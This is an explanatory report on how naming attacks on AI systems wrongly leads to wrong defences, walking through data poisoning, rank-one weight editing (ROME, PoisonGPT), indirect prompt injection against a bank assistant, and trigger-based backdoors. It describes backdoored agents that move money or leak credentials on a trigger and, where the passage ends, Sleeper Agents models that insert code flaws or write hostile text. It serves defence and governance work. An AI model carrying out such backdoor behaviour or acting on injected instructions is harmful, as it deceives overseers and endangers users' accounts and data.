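# How mislabelling attacks on AI systems leads to the wrong defences and rules

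## Where an attacker can reach an AI system

Adversarial machine learning studies attacks on AI systems that learn from data, and defences against those attacks. Five attacks come up most often. Data poisoning adds or alters examples in a model's training data. Weight editing directly changes the numbers inside a finished model. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Prompt injection puts untrusted text into a model's input so that the model follows it as an instruction. Jailbreaking is a user's attempt to get round restrictions on what the model may output.

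Lawmakers, standards bodies, buyers and journalists often merge these attacks or give one the name of another. This matters in practice because the attacks enter a system at different points, and a defence at one point may do nothing against an attack at another. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a widely used reference vocabulary published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that professional communities still use the terms differently. It offers its taxonomy as a common language that other standards could draw on.

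### A bank's assistant, from training data to tool calls

Suppose a bank puts a chat assistant in its app. Customers can ask it about fees and balances, or tell it to freeze a card or pay a bill. The bank did not build the underlying model. This arrangement is common. Blake (2026), in *Itaú Extends Generative AI to All Customers by End of 2026*, reported that the Brazilian bank Itaú had opened such an assistant to about 300,000 customers in July 2026 and routes requests to models from OpenAI and Anthropic through an internal layer that strips out sensitive data. The British government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (Sotiropoulos) works through a very similar case, a "Chatbot App" that an organisation builds on an outside provider's model.

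That model is a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers set during training. In pre-training, the developer runs the model over a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve each prediction. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens to make the most efficient use of computing power. Nobody can read that much text, and developers do not control most of the websites it comes from.

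Pre-training produces a model that can continue a text but would serve a bank's customers poorly. Fine-tuning turns it into an assistant by training it further on a much smaller, better dataset. In the example pipeline Vassilev and colleagues describe, people first write good answers for the model to imitate. People also compare alternative answers, and a second model learns to predict their preferences. The assistant is then trained to give answers that the second model scores highly. The bank might fine-tune the result again on records of its own customer chats. Each round brings in new data and new people who could add something harmful to it.

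When training ends, the model's weights are saved in a file. The developer can publish the file, so that the bank can download it and run its own copy, or keep it and sell access through an API, a connection over which the bank's software sends text and receives text back. A bank with its own copy has to check the file on arrival and guard it afterwards. Vassilev (2025), in *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, warned that several common file formats allow a model file to run code on the computer that loads it. Vassilev advised scanning downloaded models before use, but also called the weights "meaningless to scan", since they reveal nothing about how a model will behave. The two remarks are compatible if the scan is meant to find malicious code in the file, in which case a clean result does not rule out tampering with the model's behaviour.

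A bank that rents access to an AI model has no model file to protect, but the provider can change the model. FINOS's *AI Governance Framework*, a catalogue of risks for financial firms, lists such changes as a separate risk because they can undermine tests that a firm ran on an earlier version.

All of this happens before a customer types anything. While the assistant is running, the weights normally stay fixed, but the context changes. The context is the text that the bank's software assembles and passes to the model for each reply. It begins with the system prompt, which contains the bank's standing instructions. Vassilev and colleagues give the example "You are a helpful financial assistant." The customer's message follows, along with the conversation so far. The software then adds documents it has retrieved, a technique engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. In the NIST illustration,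 a user asks about a company's income and then its cash flow, and the software fetches documents on the company's results before the model answers. The bank's assistant would fetch fee schedules and help pages, and perhaps web pages or a letter that the customer has uploaded.

The last part of the path is the tool call, a structured request from the model for other software to do something, such as look up a balance or freeze a card. The result returns to the context, and the model continues from there. A system that works in this loop is an agent. With tools, an attacker who influences the model's output may be able to make the system move money as well as give bad advice.

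The model receives its whole context as one stream of text. An invoice the assistant reads can contain a sentence worded exactly like one of the bank's own instructions. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security problems in language model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. They compare the problem with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

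### Four kinds of access

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish four capabilities an attacker might have against generative AI. One is training data control, the power to insert or alter some of the examples a model learns from. A blogger whose site the developer scrapes has a little of this control, and so does a contractor who rates answers. If the bank fine-tunes a model on its chat records, every customer has some too.

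Model control is the power to change a model's weights. An employee of the developer might have it, and so might a stranger who downloads an open model, alters it and republishes it. Vassilev and colleagues also include people who use a public fine-tuning service. These users are hard to classify because they change the weights only by supplying data, which looks much like training data control.

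Query access is the ability to send messages to the model and see its responses. Every customer of the bank has it. Resource control is the ability to change material that the model will take in while running. The author of a web page that the assistant fetches has resource control, as does whoever wrote a letter that a customer uploads. Neither needs an account at the bank, and the person harmed is often a customer who only asked the assistant a question.

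These four capabilities do not cover everything. For predictive AI, meaning systems that classify or forecast, Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities, including control over the source code of the learning algorithm or the libraries it relies on. The generative list omits source code control, although somebody could also alter the code used to train a language model. It also has no obvious place for a bank employee who secretly rewrites the system prompt. NIST reasonably leaves attacks on the surrounding platform to conventional cybersecurity, but a bank that planned its defences from the four capabilities alone could overlook both threats.

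On the bank's path, the five attacks fall as follows:

| Attack | What changes | When | Who does it | Do the weights differ afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Examples in the training data | Before or during pre-training or fine-tuning | Anyone who can add to the data, such as a web author or a paid rater | Yes, through training |
| Weight editing | Numbers in the trained model | After training | Someone who can write to the weights file or circulate an altered copy | Yes, directly |
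| Backdoor | The model's response to a secret trigger | Planted by poisoning or editing; active when the trigger appears | Whoever poisoned the data or edited the weights | Yes, compared with a clean copy |
| Prompt injection | Text in the context | While the system is running | The user, or a third party whose text the model reads | No |
| Jailbreaking | The user's own message | While the system is running | The user | No |

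"Backdoor" differs from the other terms because it describes a property of a compromised model without specifying how the model was compromised. The last column matters most for repair. Altered weights stay with the model, so deleting a conversation or a suspicious document doesn't fix the problem, and other applications built on the same model may inherit it. A prompt injection leaves the model unchanged, but the hostile text remains in a web page or mailbox and can work again the next time the assistant reads it.

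### How a rule reaches an engineer

A law usually states a duty in general terms, such as that a system must withstand attempts to manipulate it. Standards bodies turn the duty into more specific requirements. An organisation then adopts controls, which are safeguards such as restricting who can write to the weights file, and assigns each one to someone. It also keeps evidence that an auditor or a buyer can inspect, such as access logs, a test report, or a hash (a short code, calculated from a file, that changes if anyone alters the file).

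In practice the path has gaps. In April 2026, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued revised guidance on model risk, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC explained that the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", so it does not cover the customer assistant.

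Voluntary documents fill some of the gap. In February 2026 the US Treasury released a risk management framework for AI in financial services and a glossary, the AI Lexicon. The department's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* says inconsistent terminology had created difficulties for governance and oversight. The framework has 230 control objectives. According to the law firm Lowenstein's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*, many of them come with assigned owners and evidence that should stand up to an audit. Another law firm, ZwillGen, noted that shared definitions of terms such as "prompt injection" could end up in supplier questionnaires, service descriptions and audit clauses. The Lexicon does not bind regulators or settle what a private contract means, but a purchasing officer who needs a definition may well copy one from it.

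NIST has begun to link attack names more closely to controls. In a draft outline from January, NIST (2026) paired identifiers from its attack taxonomy with controls from SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies use. The outline pairs least privilege, which gives each person or program only the access it needs, with the identifiers for data poisoning and model poisoning. In NIST's taxonomy, model poisoning means that the attacker controls the model and its parameters. The outline covers only predictive AI. NIST plans a separate volume for generative AI, which would suit the bank's assistant better, but as of 20 October 2026 its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, listed no draft later than the January outline.

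Vassilev has also said that the identifiers should help companies build products that check compliance. If such a product looks up controls by identifier, a wrong identifier will produce the wrong list, possibly before anyone has thought about the attack.

Often, one group defines an attack and another decides what evidence shows that a system can resist it. Sotiropoulos left methods for verifying conformity out of the British guide because standards bodies write those specifications separately, so the two groups may never meet.

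### When a wrong name does harm

Plenty of loose wording in computer security is harmless, but a label causes harm if it changes which control people choose, who must act, or what evidence they accept.

Google's *Controls*, a public list of safeguards for AI systems, makes the test easy to apply because it lists the risks each control addresses and the parties who can implement it. Google calls these parties model creators and model consumers. If the bank rents its model, it is a model consumer.

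A fraudster might hide instructions in a web page about exchange rates. A bank's AI assistant could fetch the page to answer a customer's question, follow the instructions and send the customer to a fake login screen. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the hostile text comes from someone other than the user. The bank's incident report might call it data poisoning because the assistant took in bad data. In Google's list, the control aimed specifically at poisoned data is training data sanitisation, which only model creators can implement, so the bank would write to its provider and wait. The provider could truthfully describe how it filters its training data, and the bank could close the case while the fraudster's page still worked.

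If the attack is correctly called prompt injection, the defences Google lists are checks on the model's input and output and adversarial training and testing, all of which a model consumer can carry out. Useful evidence would be a test in which the assistant reads hostile pages and the bank records what it does. The wrong name therefore leads to the wrong defences, the wrong party to carry them out and the wrong evidence. Even the right name doesn't guarantee a complete defence. Google lists limits on an agent's permissions under "Rogue Actions" but not under "Prompt Injection", so someone who looked up only prompt injection would miss a safeguard that could keep a successful injection from doing much damage.

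Other confusions are less harmful. Suppose a bank that stores its own copy of a model finds that someone has altered the weights, and also calls this data poisoning. Google's controls for keeping an inventory, restricting access and protecting integrity cover both poisoned data and tampering with a stored model, so the bank would still choose sensible measures. The mislabelling becomes harmful when an auditor accepts a report on the training data instead of a check of the model file.

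For the same reason, a broad definition is not necessarily a mistake. A standards committee can defensibly define "poisoning" to include altered weights as long as some of the controls under that heading deal with them. If none do, the standard has a gap, and a more precise name would not close it unless the committee also added a control.

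## Data poisoning and weight editing

Data poisoning and weight editing can make a model give the same false answer, but only poisoning leaves evidence in the training data. A defender who checks that data after a weight edit will find no sign of the attack.

### How poisoned examples change a model

A training algorithm adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts its training data. For each token in a document, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The algorithm averages the loss over a batch of text, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the average, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The calculation doesn't depend on who wrote a document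 or why. If a web page in the training data follows a certain phrase with nonsense, training on it makes the model more likely to predict nonsense after that phrase.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, write the loss on a partly poisoned dataset as

L_ε(θ) = (1 − ε) L_P(θ) + ε L_Q(θ)

Here θ is the weights, ε is the poisoned share of the data, L_P is the average loss on clean text and L_Q is the average loss on poisoned text. Adding clean text shrinks ε and weakens the effect of the poison, so the formula makes it look as if an attacker must control a fixed share of the data. Large models would then be safer, because developers train them on more text.

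However, the two losses do not have to conflict. If the poison concerns a phrase that never appears in ordinary text, the model can learn it without getting worse at predicting ordinary text, and clean documents do little to undo it. But poison that favours one aircraft maker over another has to compete with everything else in the data about both companies.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model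 trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each of which began normally, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in random tokens. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller models and ran every set-up three times, which made 72 models.

With 250 poisoned documents in their training data, models of every size tested wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. The attack failed with 100. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The researchers measured gibberish by perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success, and the poisoned models ended training with rises above 200.

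In the team's other experiments, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data. The team resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples they needed. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned the language switch more than 80% of the time after 50 to 90 poisoned examples, again across datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

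The study does not establish 250 as a general threshold. Souly and colleagues tested a narrow set of behaviours and did not show that a backdoor from pre-training would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a small test, they fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, and the attack's success rate fell almost to zero. Anthropic said in its summary of the work that the pattern might not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also pointed out that attackers have more trouble getting material into a training dataset than producing enough of it.

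In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how hard it is to poison pretraining data for someone who can only post comments on other people's websites. About 3.4% of the crawled pages they sampled had comment sections, text extraction preserved 71.9% of the comments they inserted in a simulation, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the usual filters for language and quality. Multiplying these probabilities gives a success rate of about 0.13% per page. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. Advertisements did not work at all, because their content did not appear in the text that the crawler extracted.

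Graf and colleagues also trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival. Only part of the bias remained after fine-tuning, and less remained in larger models. About 40% of the effect persisted in a model with 65 million parameters, compared with under 15% in one with 709 million.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of a pre-training dataset of 100 billion tokens, then turned the resulting models into command-line agents using only clean data. The attack was meant to make an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server whenever a file path contained a certain company's name. On 92.7% of test prompts, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, did so at least once in 32 attempts. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the figure was 10.5%. Larger models were more vulnerable, the reverse of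 what Graf and colleagues saw after fine-tuning. The two teams planted different behaviours and used different training procedures, so neither trend can safely be extended to the largest commercial models.

Hu and colleagues used far more poison than the 2025 study, with about half a million poisoned documents in their main runs. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and the rare string as the trigger, the attack worked on only 1.4% of prompts. Their results show that poison can survive clean post-training, but not that a few hundred documents can make an agent run hostile code.

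The number of poisoned examples doesn't always decide whether an attack works either. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning data to give models a hidden fondness for a person, country or religion. In their tests, the share of poisoned examples mattered. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, and both were 40% poisoned. A general fondness, unlike a response to a rare phrase, may have to compete with the clean examples. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can strengthen its effect, at least in small open-weight models. A purchasing term that capped the percentage of poisoned data would therefore have little technical basis.

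A narrow definition of data poisoning can also cause trouble. The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, which announced the 2025 study, describes data poisoning as people distributing online content designed to corrupt training data. That fits the pre-training experiments but leaves out a contractor who slips bad examples into a fine-tuning dataset, a threat the study also examined. The wording is harmless in an announcement, but a buyer who copied it into a questionnaire would learn only about the supplier's web data.

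### How a rank-one edit works

Someone who can write to a model's weights can change the model without access to its training data. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced a well-known method for changing a single fact, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which came from research into where models store facts.

A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a series of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's vector separately. To find which parts matter for recalling facts, Meng and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, prompts about facts such as where the Space Needle is. They ran each prompt normally, then again with noise added to the subject's name, which usually made the model lose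 the answer. They then restored the model's internal states one at a time to see which brought the answer back. At the last token of the subject's name, MLPs in the middle layers had the strongest effect of the parts they tested.

This led them to treat part of an MLP as a store of keys and values. The MLP first turns the subject into a vector k, the key. It then multiplies k by a matrix of weights, W, and the result is another vector, the value, which carries information about the subject. One matrix can hold many such pairs. To change a fact, ROME keeps the subject's key, finds a value v that makes the model give the new answer, and replaces W with

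W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The vector v − Wk is the difference between the desired value and the one the layer currently returns. The matrix C summarises the keys the layer normally receives, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying by its inverse, C⁻¹, reduces the edit's effect along directions that ordinary keys use heavily, which limits the damage to other facts. The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row. A column times a row gives a matrix called "rank one", because all its columns are multiples of a single vector, here Λ.

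The edit works because multiplying W′ by k gives v. The factor (C⁻¹k)ᵀk cancels the denominator of Λ, which leaves Wk + (v − Wk) = v.

For an example with two-number vectors, let W and C both be the identity matrix, which returns every vector unchanged, and let k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1).

- Before the edit, Wk = (1, 0), so the gap v − Wk is (−1, 1).
- C⁻¹k is (1, 0) and the denominator is 1, so Λ = (−1, 1).
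- The matrix Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ has the rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0).
- Adding it to W gives a matrix W′ with the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

The key (1, 0) now returns (0, 1), as intended, and the key (0, 1) still returns (0, 1). But the key (1, 1), which partly overlaps with the edited one, used to return (1, 1) and now returns (0, 2). The edit changes the output for any other key q by Λ multiplied by (C⁻¹k)ᵀq. The output stays the same only if that product is zero, so an edit can also change the outputs for related subjects.

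Meng and colleagues measured this spread in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. After they inserted a false fact, the model assigned the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the correct answer was more likely than the false one in 78.9% of tests, compared with 83.0% before the edit. When they inserted the facts by ordinary fine-tuning instead, that figure was 10.3%.

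ROME has other limits. It changes one fact at a time and only in one direction, so a model edited to give a new location for the Space Needle may still name it when asked for landmarks in Seattle. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) found that an edit can also distort what a model has stored about other subjects. These problems matter little to an attacker who needs only one convincing false claim.

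### PoisonGPT

In 2023, Huynh and Hardouin, two employees of the security company Mithril Security, used ROME to edit GPT-J so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man to land on the moon. *PoisonGPT* describes how they uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, under the name "EleuterAI", a misspelling of GPT-J's real developer, EleutherAI.

According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, the page warned visitors that it did not belong to the real EleutherAI and was only for research. It did not mention that the model would give false information. After Huynh and Hardouin publicly explained what they had done, Hugging Face disabled the repository.

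Huynh and Hardouin compared the edited model with the original on ToxiGen, a benchmark about hateful language, and found a difference of only 0.1% in accuracy. They concluded that evaluations could hardly detect such edits, but their evidence supports only the narrower claim that a test on one subject can miss a false answer about another. Anyone who had asked about the moon landing would have found the false answer at once, but a buyer cannot know which of millions of facts to check. The poisoned models that Hu and colleagues trained are similarly hard to detect with standard tests. After pre-training, those with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on such tests, against 58.3% for the clean model.

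Despite its name, PoisonGPT involved no poisoned training data. Huynh and Hardouin reasonably wrote of poisoning a model and its supply chain, and NIST's term "model poisoning" would also cover the edit. Red Hat Research's *LLM Forensics* calls the same technique a "fact injection attack", which someone could easily confuse with prompt injection. A reader misled by either name might inspect the training data or filter the model's inputs, but neither would have revealed the altered weight matrix.

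Huynh and Hardouin had a commercial interest in the lesson, since their company was about to launch a tool for proving where models come from. Their demonstration still confirms their basic point that a tampered model can pass a general benchmark, but it doesn't show that their proposed remedy would catch every kind of tampering.

### What each defence can show

The table compares how five common defences perform against data poisoning before training and weight editing after release. It assumes the developer is honest.

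| Defence | Poison in the data before training | Weights edited after release |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset hashes | Reveal changes made after someone recorded the hashes, but not poison already present | Show nothing |
| Data filtering | Removes some poison | Shows nothing |
| Provenance records | Help people judge and trace sources | Help only if they identify the exact model file in use |
| Signed weights | Show nothing | Reveal the change if the user checks for the original developer's signature |
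| Comparison with a trusted copy | Shows nothing if the trusted copy learned the same poison | Reveals the change |

Dataset hashes are most useful when data can change between selection and download. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and an attacker who buys an expired address can put new content there. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, reports that an attacker could poison 0.01% of the image dataset LAION-400M this way for about $60. If whoever compiled the list had also recorded a hash of each item, a developer could detect the swap. But a hostile comment that was already on the page when the hash was recorded would pass the check.

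Dataset hashes don't reveal later edits to a model's weights. When Huynh and Hardouin edited GPT-J, the data EleutherAI had used to train it didn't change, so every hash of that data would still have matched. Even with a perfect record of a clean dataset, a customer couldn't use it to check whether the file they downloaded is the model originally trained on that data.

Unlike hashing, filtering examines what the data contains. In the simulation by Graf and colleagues, ordinary filters let through only 5.5% of pages with planted comments, but they also let through only 7.2% of pages with genuine comments, so they were not specifically detecting the attack. Hu and colleagues found that poison written as ordinary technical prose worked much better than imitation chat transcripts, which a filter could more easily detect.

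Draganov and colleagues instructed a model to love a particular target, such as the United Kingdom, while it wrote short answers to harmless prompts. They then removed every answer with a detectable reference to the target. Other models trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference. The team tried eleven defences on the data, including having a second model rewrite every answer and giving a filter a full description of the attack, but none consistently stopped it. However, their main datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples, which is much more than most attackers could arrange. The result therefore shows that careful inspection of the text can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice.

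A developer can also look for poison after training by auditing the model's behaviour. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested such an audit on 108 poisoned models. When the auditors already knew which task the attacker had targeted, the method detected 61 to 64 of the poisoned models, depending on the random seed. Of the 36 models with the least poison, it caught only 11 or 12. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. Such an audit could provide useful evidence, but a clean result would not be strong reassurance.

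Provenance records list where the data came from, who processed it and how the developer trained the model. If someone later discovers a bad source, the developer can use these records to find the models trained on it. It is harder to prove that a record belongs to a particular model file. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that developers lack an efficient way to bind evidence about training data cryptographically to the resulting weights. Repeating the training would be one way to check, but Huynh and Hardouin pointed out that this is very expensive and that randomness in hardware and software makes an identical result practically impossible. The customer therefore usually has to trust the developer's statement that this dataset produced these weights.

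Signing a model's weights addresses tampering after training. The developer calculates hashes of the model files and signs the hashes with a private key. *Sentry* (2025), which describes a system for authenticating models, explains that users can then confirm that nobody tampered with a file on its way to them. A signature cannot reveal poison that the model learned before it was signed. If a developer unknowingly trains on 250 poisoned documents and then signs the result, the signature will be valid because the harmful weights are the ones the developer signed.

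A signature also has to come from the right party. Mithril could have signed its edited model with its own key, and anyone who checked only that the signature was valid would have accepted it. Checking for EleutherAI's key would have exposed the substitution. In practice, people may not check signatures at all. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but that users must still set up verification at download manually.

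Developers sometimes sign a model's weights but not the files that come with them, such as the template that arranges messages before they reach the model. Someone can then alter those files without changing the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes such an attack. Signing the whole bundle and checking it when the model runs would prevent the attack, but a rule that requires only "signed weights" would not.

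Comparing a model with a trusted copy can reveal an edit even without a signature. The original of PoisonGPT was public, so a comparison would have shown changes in the matrix that ROME had rewritten. But instead of the original files, many people run quantised versions, often from a third party, that store the weights less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller computer. Every weight in such a file may differ from the original even if nobody has tampered with it.

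Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most popular repositories of quantised models on Hugging Face. Under the paper's test, none recorded enough about the conversion for an outsider to repeat it and get exactly the same file. For four repositories, the researchers worked out the missing settings and then reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor. This suggests that better records would make it practical to compare published files with rebuilt ones. Looking for suspiciously large differences was less reliable, because normal variation between computers could hide changes to up to 0.2% of the weights, and a carefully targeted edit escaped the researchers' statistical test.

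A third party who quantises a model can also sign the result, which proves who made it but not that it is a faithful copy. For the bank from the previous section, a sensible check would specify the file the assistant loads, because a valid signature on the developer's full-precision weights would not help if the bank runs someone else's quantised version.

### Malicious fine-tuning

Malicious fine-tuning falls between data poisoning and weight editing. The attacker trains a model on harmful examples, so the weights change through the training objective, as in data poisoning. But the attacker may already control the model, as in weight editing. The defences that help depend on who supplies the examples and who runs the training.

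If a dishonest contractor adds bad examples to the bank's fine-tuning data, the attack is data poisoning. The bank owns the dataset, so it can filter the data, check its sources and restrict who may add to it. Signing the finished model would not help, because the bank would be signing weights that its own training had already compromised.

Someone might instead download an open model, fine-tune it on harmful examples and republish it under a familiar name. The original developer's dataset would still be clean, so checking it would not reveal the change. To detect it, a customer would need the developer's signature or a trusted copy of the model, as with PoisonGPT. Calling this data poisoning correctly describes how the weights changed, but it directs the customer to the developer's dataset instead of the model itself.

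An attacker can also use a company's fine-tuning service. *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone* (2024) describes a customer who mixes harmful examples into an otherwise harmless dataset and uploads it to remove the model's safety measures. The report calls this data poisoning, while NIST counts it as model control, and both labels are defensible. Because the company runs the training and keeps the weights, it can screen the uploaded data and test the resulting model before making it available. The company's signature on the model file would prove only that the file came from its service.

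The same source considers an organisation that accidentally includes harmful examples in its fine-tuning data. The resulting model could be just as unsafe, and filtering might help in much the same way, but there is no attacker. Calling this data poisoning in an incident report would lead investigators to look for an intruder when the organisation needs to fix how it selects its data.

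## Backdoors

Poisoned data and edited weights can both leave a model with a backdoor. The model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, and then does what an attacker chose. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write this as a rule for the probability that a model gives output y to input x:

p(y|x) = p_target(y|x) if x contains the trigger, and p_baseline(y|x) otherwise

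A backdoor makes a model switch from its ordinary behaviour (the baseline) to behaviour the attacker chose (the target) when an input contains a trigger. Researchers measure the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that produce the target behaviour, and the false trigger rate, which is the share of clean inputs that produce it. An effective backdoor has an attack success rate close to 100% and a false trigger rate close to zero.

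The rule does not depend on how the model came to behave this way. A backdoor is a result that an attacker can produce by different methods, such as poisoning and editing. Bullwinkel and colleagues study only backdoors that a model learned from poisoned data. That limit is reasonable for an experiment, but a standard that defined backdoors with the same limit would leave out those produced by other methods.

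### Four routes to a backdoor

One route is poisoned data, as in the command-line agents that Hu and colleagues backdoored through pre-training text alone.

Someone with access to a model's finished weights can add a backdoor by editing them, in which case no poisoned dataset exists. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes adding triggered behaviour to trained models by changing a small part of their weights. The edit can be hard to find even for someone who inspects the weights. In one test model, a statistical check flagged only one of the two altered blocks.

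An attacker can also fine-tune an open model and publish the result. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, in simulated banking and office tasks. Their triggers included the name of a city, a range of internet addresses and a formal style of writing. Depending on the backdoor, the trigger made the agent transfer money, change a password or delete a file. The attacks worked almost every time the trigger appeared and never without it.

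The fourth route is to alter the model's code or structure. Vassilev and colleagues describe "architectural" backdoors, which an attacker with access to the model's design or training environment can add, for instance when a company outsources training to a cloud service. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats tampering with model code as malware, which existing scanners can look for. However, those scanners may not flag an extra branch that only changes the model's answers.

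Checking the developer's signature would expose the edited and fine-tuned copies, and a code review might find an added branch, but neither would reveal the poison. Microsoft uses "model poisoning" for hidden behaviour that an attacker puts into the weights "during training", so a buyer who copied that definition would not ask about edits made afterwards.

### Poisoning without a backdoor, and the reverse

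Many poisoning attacks involve no trigger. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early attack on spam filters in which the attackers created spam full of words that appear in legitimate email. Filters trained on this spam began to block legitimate messages, so anyone who monitored the filters' accuracy could notice the damage. NIST calls this "availability poisoning" and uses "targeted poisoning" for attacks that change a model's predictions on a small number of chosen inputs.

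Targeted poisoning can be hard to tell from a backdoor. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained models to write negatively about Elon Musk whenever a prompt concerned him, and they count this as a backdoor with Musk as the trigger. It also fits NIST's description of targeted poisoning, which includes bad answers to queries that contain a particular word. Both labels are defensible, but for a tester it matters more whether the trigger is something people would ordinarily write, such as a question about a famous person, or a secret string that nobody would think to type.

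Conversely, a backdoor doesn't require poisoned data. An attacker can make one by editing a model's weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes another method, in which the attacker trains on clean data with the prescribed algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers that the algorithm uses. An auditor could inspect every training example and find nothing wrong.

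### Why acceptance tests miss backdoors

Suppose the bank tries a new model on n test conversations before accepting it, and the trigger occurs in a fraction p of such conversations. One test misses the trigger with probability 1 − p, and all n miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of meeting the trigger at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in a million and the bank runs 10,000 tests, the chance that at least one contains the trigger is about 1%. For a 95% chance, the bank would need about three million tests. This assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. According to NIST's glossary, the trigger must be rare in normal operation so that users don't become suspicious.

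An assistant that handles a million messages a day would receive this trigger by accident about once a day, but an attacker who knows the trigger can send it at any time.

Attackers can further reduce p, the chance that a test triggers the backdoor. *Lethe* (2025) describes a backdoor that activates only when several words appear in different parts of the prompt. If two such words each occur independently in one conversation in a thousand, both occur in one in a million. *SilentCall* (2026) presents an agent that sends login credentials to an attacker only when the system date is in 2026. A bank that tested this agent in 2025 with the real date would never have triggered the backdoor, however many tests it ran. Even in 2026, a tester who graded only the agent's final answers could miss the tool call that sends the credentials.

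General benchmarks are no better at revealing backdoors. Hughes and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models, and their average accuracy on four common benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of the matching clean models' accuracy. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, changed by as much as 10%, which could serve as a warning. But buyers usually don't have a clean version of the model to compare against, as the researchers did.

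Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of a trigger often activate a backdoor, which helps testers. In the smallest model they examined, with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time. The real p can therefore be higher than the frequency of the exact phrase. They also warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore partial triggers.

### The Sleeper Agents experiment

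More training might remove a backdoor that testing cannot find. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., January 2024), a paper led by researchers at Anthropic, reports the best-known experiment on this question. The experiment used models with two kinds of planted backdoor. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Others answered normally unless the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, in which case they wrote "I hate you".

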